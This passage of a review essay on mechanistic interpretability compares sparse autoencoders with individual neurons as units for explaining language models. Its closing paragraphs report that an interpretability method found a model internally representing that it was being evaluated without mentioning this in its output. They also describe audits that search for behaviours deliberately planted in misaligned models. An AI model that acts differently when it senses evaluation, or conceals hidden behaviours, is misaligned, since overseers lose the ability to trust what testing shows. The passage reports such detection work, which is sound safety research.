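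Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma-2-2B. To test detection, they generated texts with and without each concept. Four other methods detected the concepts better than the SAE, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present. To test steering, they had the model answer a question such as "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They picked the SAE feature that best predicted the concept and increased its strength as the model wrote. A language model then judged whether the answer was fluent and relevant and whether it contained the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning both worked better than steering with the SAE feature.

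The detection results make sense in hindsight, because an SAE computes its features from the activations. The features cannot contain information that the activations lack, and they lose some. In response to these studies, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

### Does the search for unknown concepts rescue the method?

Peng and colleagues reply that detection and steering both start from a concept the researcher has already named. In the couplet study, and in HypotheSAEs' search for what makes people click on headlines, the concept was the result. They argue that an SAE, unlike a classifier or a prompt, can produce a list of candidates nobody thought of. They add that an imprecise feature does less harm in a search, because once researchers have used it to find a candidate such as "surprise", they can label the headlines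 for surprise directly and stop using the SAE.

The distinction fits the published results, but an advantage in discovery has to be tested separately against other methods. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report some of these tests in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Neel Nanda co-authored both this paper and the 113-task study. The team ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 features each text activated. To find out how two collections of texts differ, they looked for the features whose frequencies differed most between them.

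On collections with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres, the top five features scored 0.75 to 0.8 for similarity to the true difference, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. The researchers then compared the answers of different chatbots. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those of a language model that read the answers directly, and using the language model cost two to eight times as much. The researchers found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

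In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with an odd combination of qualities, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them in only some orderings of the texts. But the SAE method left more work for a person, because 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs, and even a filtered list contains many pairs that correlate only by chance.

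These results support the reply for the analysis of text collections, but the reply does not fully answer the objection. Testing a dictionary on known concepts also measures its coverage. If a dictionary has no good feature for "basketball player", searching it cannot reveal that basketball players matter. Suppose that 20 concepts affect an outcome and the dictionary isolates 12 of them. Every hypothesis it suggests might pass a test on new data while the other eight concepts go undetected.

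Many features also track wording more than meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, sampled 1,000 features from an SAE trained on single tokens. For only 17.2 per cent of them, at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation mark could account for. The figure was 34.8 per cent for an SAE trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens.

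The difference matters when a concept can appear without its usual words. A model that switches to another line of reasoning often writes "wait", but it can also write "let's return and try another". After the researchers removed such cue words, the SAE trained on passages still detected 66 per cent of these switches, while two SAEs trained on tokens detected less than 5 per cent.

The reply is also weakest when the goal is to find out what a model computes, which is what first drew many researchers to SAEs. A researcher studying headlines can discard the SAE once it has suggested a concept, but the claim that a model planned a rhyme is about the model itself, so checking it requires intervening in the model. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some people consider known concepts, such as sycophancy, the more important problem, and success in discovery gives those people no reason to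 return to SAEs.

### The same data can yield different features

SAEs start from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same data can learn substantially different dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a standard SAE with 12,288 directions on activations from the image model CLIP, and only about 4,000 of them closely matched directions from other runs. A feature that appears in just one run may still describe something real, but a researcher who had trained the SAE again might have reported different concepts.

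The features also change with the size of the dictionary. A feature can split into narrower ones, so that separate features for dogs and cats might replace a feature for pets. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but stops activating on inputs that a narrower feature covers. A "pet" feature, for example, may not activate on texts about dogs.

Both problems follow from the pressure towards sparsity. Suppose a text about a dog has the activation p + d, where p and d are perpendicular unit vectors for "pet" and "dog". If the SAE represents them separately, it uses two features with a total strength of 2. A single "pet dog" feature reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The combined version uses fewer of the active features that a TopK SAE allows and incurs a smaller L1 penalty, so training pushes the SAE towards it.

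In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured this using inputs that begin with particular letters. For each dictionary, they found the feature that best detected inputs that begin with "a". The table shows how often that feature was active on inputs with four different second letters.

| Directions in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
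| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those inputs instead of the "a" feature. Someone who had seen only "ah" inputs would have thought the "a" feature was perfect.

### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

SAEs can also score well without having found what a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some of the weights stay random. In one test, the researchers replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. SAEs with a fixed random dictionary did modestly worse than trained ones. When the dictionary's directions could move slightly from their random starting points, the SAEs closely matched fully trained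 ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. In classification with the best five features for each task, the partly random versions trailed by only 3 to 8 per cent.

Another check is to apply the same SAE method to an untrained language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. Meloux and colleagues point out that SAEs, probes and other methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network probably preserves much of the structure of its input text, and an SAE can detect that structure.

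Neither check shows that trained features are meaningless. In the protein study, for example, features matched biologists' concepts only when the SAE was trained on the real model. Reconstruction and easy classification tasks are therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects what a model has learned. Meloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation.

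### A theory of atomic features

If SAE features depend so much on how researchers train the SAE, there may be no true features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also wrote the position paper with two others, argue that there are, and that changing dictionaries are what one should expect. Their theory starts from an assumption:

f(x) = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that a model computes for a text x. Each a is the direction of one "atomic" feature, and each z is that feature's strength. At most K of the M features have nonzero strength for a given text. The directions must also differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from f(x).

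The researchers prove that this description is unique in one sense. If every combination of K atoms can occur, any smaller dictionary that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some texts. Real texts surely do not include every combination, so the theorem is an idealisation.

A real SAE has fewer directions than there are atoms and describes texts only approximately. For this case, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove what they call the recovery principle, which says that larger and larger dictionaries recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. An SAE with m directions recovers atom i if

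pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. The SAE must also allow the right number of active features per text.

They illustrate the principle with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. The word saves space until the person sees a tree on its own. Describing that tree takes the invented word plus a second one meaning "without the pavement", which is no better than having had separate words for "tree" and "pavement" all along.

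The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for ranks up to about √(m/C). With C = 1 and a dictionary of 10,000 directions, the guarantee covers only the 100 most common atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

### Three predictions

The researchers tested three predictions of the recovery principle on a Google model's and an Nvidia model's embeddings of 90 million texts. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 directions, and counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

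The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 directions, 72.6 per cent of directions for the Google model and 69.4 per cent for the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger SAEs.

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on five collections of text, some of which had no datasets in common. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched across pairs of collections. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and the share was usually close to zero.

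The third is that a large enough SAE should contain both broad features and related narrower ones, so a broad feature that has split should eventually return. The researchers tested this on initial letters, places and biological species. At every level of detail, the features matched the true categories best in one of the two largest SAEs. The "a" feature in the table above disappeared and then returned, as predicted. The largest SAE for the Google model also contained chains of increasingly specific features, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

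The theory also explains some polysemantic SAE features. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 features was active on the verb "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate feature for each. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the mixed direction a molecule and the separate directions atoms. A small dictionary combines atoms into a molecule to save space, and a larger one splits the molecule back into atoms.

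These tests are good evidence that SAEs find something more stable than the early reports suggested, but weaker evidence for atoms. The predictions were only that "many" features should match, so 26 per cent counts as a success and it is unclear what would have counted as a failure. Principal components are also easy to beat, because they must be at right angles to one another and depend heavily on the collection. A tougher comparison would be SAEs trained on an untrained model's embeddings, which would show how much of the overlap comes from the texts alone.

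The smaller SAEs also allowed fewer active features per text than the larger ones. When the researchers removed that difference, the "a" feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active features. The clearest example of a feature's return therefore did not depend on dictionary size alone. They tested only models that embed whole texts, and they suggest studying the residual stream next.

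### Making separate runs agree

Choi and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more consistent by changing how the SAE finds the active features. An ordinary encoder computes all the strengths in one step. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 0) gave strengths of 3 for French, 0 for cookery and 1.8 for code. An SAE that keeps the two largest strengths would use French and code and rebuild the activation as (4.08, 1.44), although French alone would rebuild it exactly. A trained encoder can avoid some of these errors, but Choi and colleagues found that many remain and suspected that these errors distort the dictionary during training.

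ConSDL has no encoder. It searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions separately for each activation, then updates the dictionary. It also corrects the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty and discourages excessive similarity between directions that are active together.

On artificial data with a known dictionary, ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The directions found by a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 true directions, but 0.18 when there were 12,288.

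On real activations from two image models and two small language models, ConSDL's directions agreed across runs 17.6 per cent better than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its feature strengths agreed 35.9 per cent better. The gains over the best competitor on each measure were small, at 1.9 and 13.3 per cent. ConSDL also takes more computing, and nobody has tried it on a model with billions of parameters.

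In the artificial data, the methods that produced the most consistent features across runs also came closest to the true dictionary. Agreement between runs does not by itself show that the features are right, since a method that made the same mistake every time would also produce perfect agreement.

One of ConSDL's results seems to contradict the atomic theory. A small dictionary had one direction for golden retrievers, while one four times as large had six narrower ones instead, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The theory predicts that the broad feature will survive alongside the narrow ones, as it did in ordinary SAEs. The six directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 with the old direction and about 0.5 with one another. If each were an equal mixture of "retriever" and one detail, with all of these at right angles, the similarities would be 0.71 and 0.5. The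 six directions may therefore be molecules, in which case a larger dictionary or a looser limit should separate "retriever" from the details, and a failure to do so would be evidence against the theory.

### The case for neurons

Researchers at Goodfire, the company behind the Alzheimer's study, think the field gave up on neurons too soon. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce.

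In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to weaknesses in the network's design and in the tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, whereas superposition would lead one to expect them to mix unrelated concepts.

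For most of the remaining mixtures, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts to detect concepts related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines.

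### How Goodfire tested its descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

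Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways.

1. A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. It predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting the predicted activations in its place repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. This applies where the neuron is strongly active.
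3. It wrote new text to activate the neuron, and some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first result is the least informative, because even a poor description, such as "stop" for the "don't stop" feature, can do well against random text. The second is much stronger evidence, because it measures whether a description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that the model depends on. The third shows that a description can lead to examples beyond those it was based on, but not that the description covers everything that activates the neuron.

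Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

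### Many readable neurons at once

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

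| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire did not alter that expert's neurons. When inneratom-ai included them in the count, it found that the model had kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8 per cent. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear description, no person could read that many to understand one token. A researcher would still need a way to pick out the few that matter for a given question.

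In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of texts used to describe neurons. Many people want interpretability because models may behave badly in situations nobody foresaw. A description that works on ordinary text may leave out what a neuron does in those situations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. SAEs had the same weakness, probably because in both cases training on labels is hard to beat once the concept is known. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models, so SAEs are not the only way to search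 for unknown concepts.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two accounts of polysemantic neurons lead to different predictions. If a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron because they rarely occur together, many groupings should work almost equally well, so networks trained from different random starting points should group different concepts. Judges who don't know which concepts came from the same neuron should find those concepts no more closely related than concepts from different neurons. If recursive generalization is right, the judges should usually see a connection between a neuron's concepts, and copies of the network saved during training should show one concept developing from another.

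Superposition also requires later parts of the network to read the shared directions. Cammarata re-examined a well-known vision circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, and found that nothing later in the network read that combination. This is only one vision circuit, so it doesn't establish whether language models use superposition. It would be strong evidence for superposition if later neurons clearly used concepts that no single earlier neuron carries, while a thorough search that found hardly any such cases would favour Goodfire's view.

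Choosing between neurons and SAE features as tools requires a different comparison. Researchers could describe both kinds of unit in the same model, using the same resources for each, and test the descriptions on passages chosen to be confusing. They could then replace the units' activations, whole layers at a time, with predictions from the descriptions and measure how well the model still works. They should also apply the same procedure to fixed random directions and to an untrained model. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate, which would at least show how much the estimate depends on who decides what counts as one job.

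SAEs might still be useful even if neurons did better in this comparison. Goodfire's claim is about the hidden units in MLPs, and the 1,536 numbers in a text embedding are not such units. In the headline study, searching the SAE features produced better hypotheses than searching the raw embedding.

Audits of models with planted behaviours would test the methods on a task closer to their intended use, and can also include methods that have no units to describe. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. AI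 agents using the method also beat the baselines on an automated test in which they had to identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers could give separate groups of agents neurons, SAE features or written descriptions and have each group investigate the same set of altered models without access to the training data. They could then count how many of the planted behaviours each group found and how many it reported that were not there.
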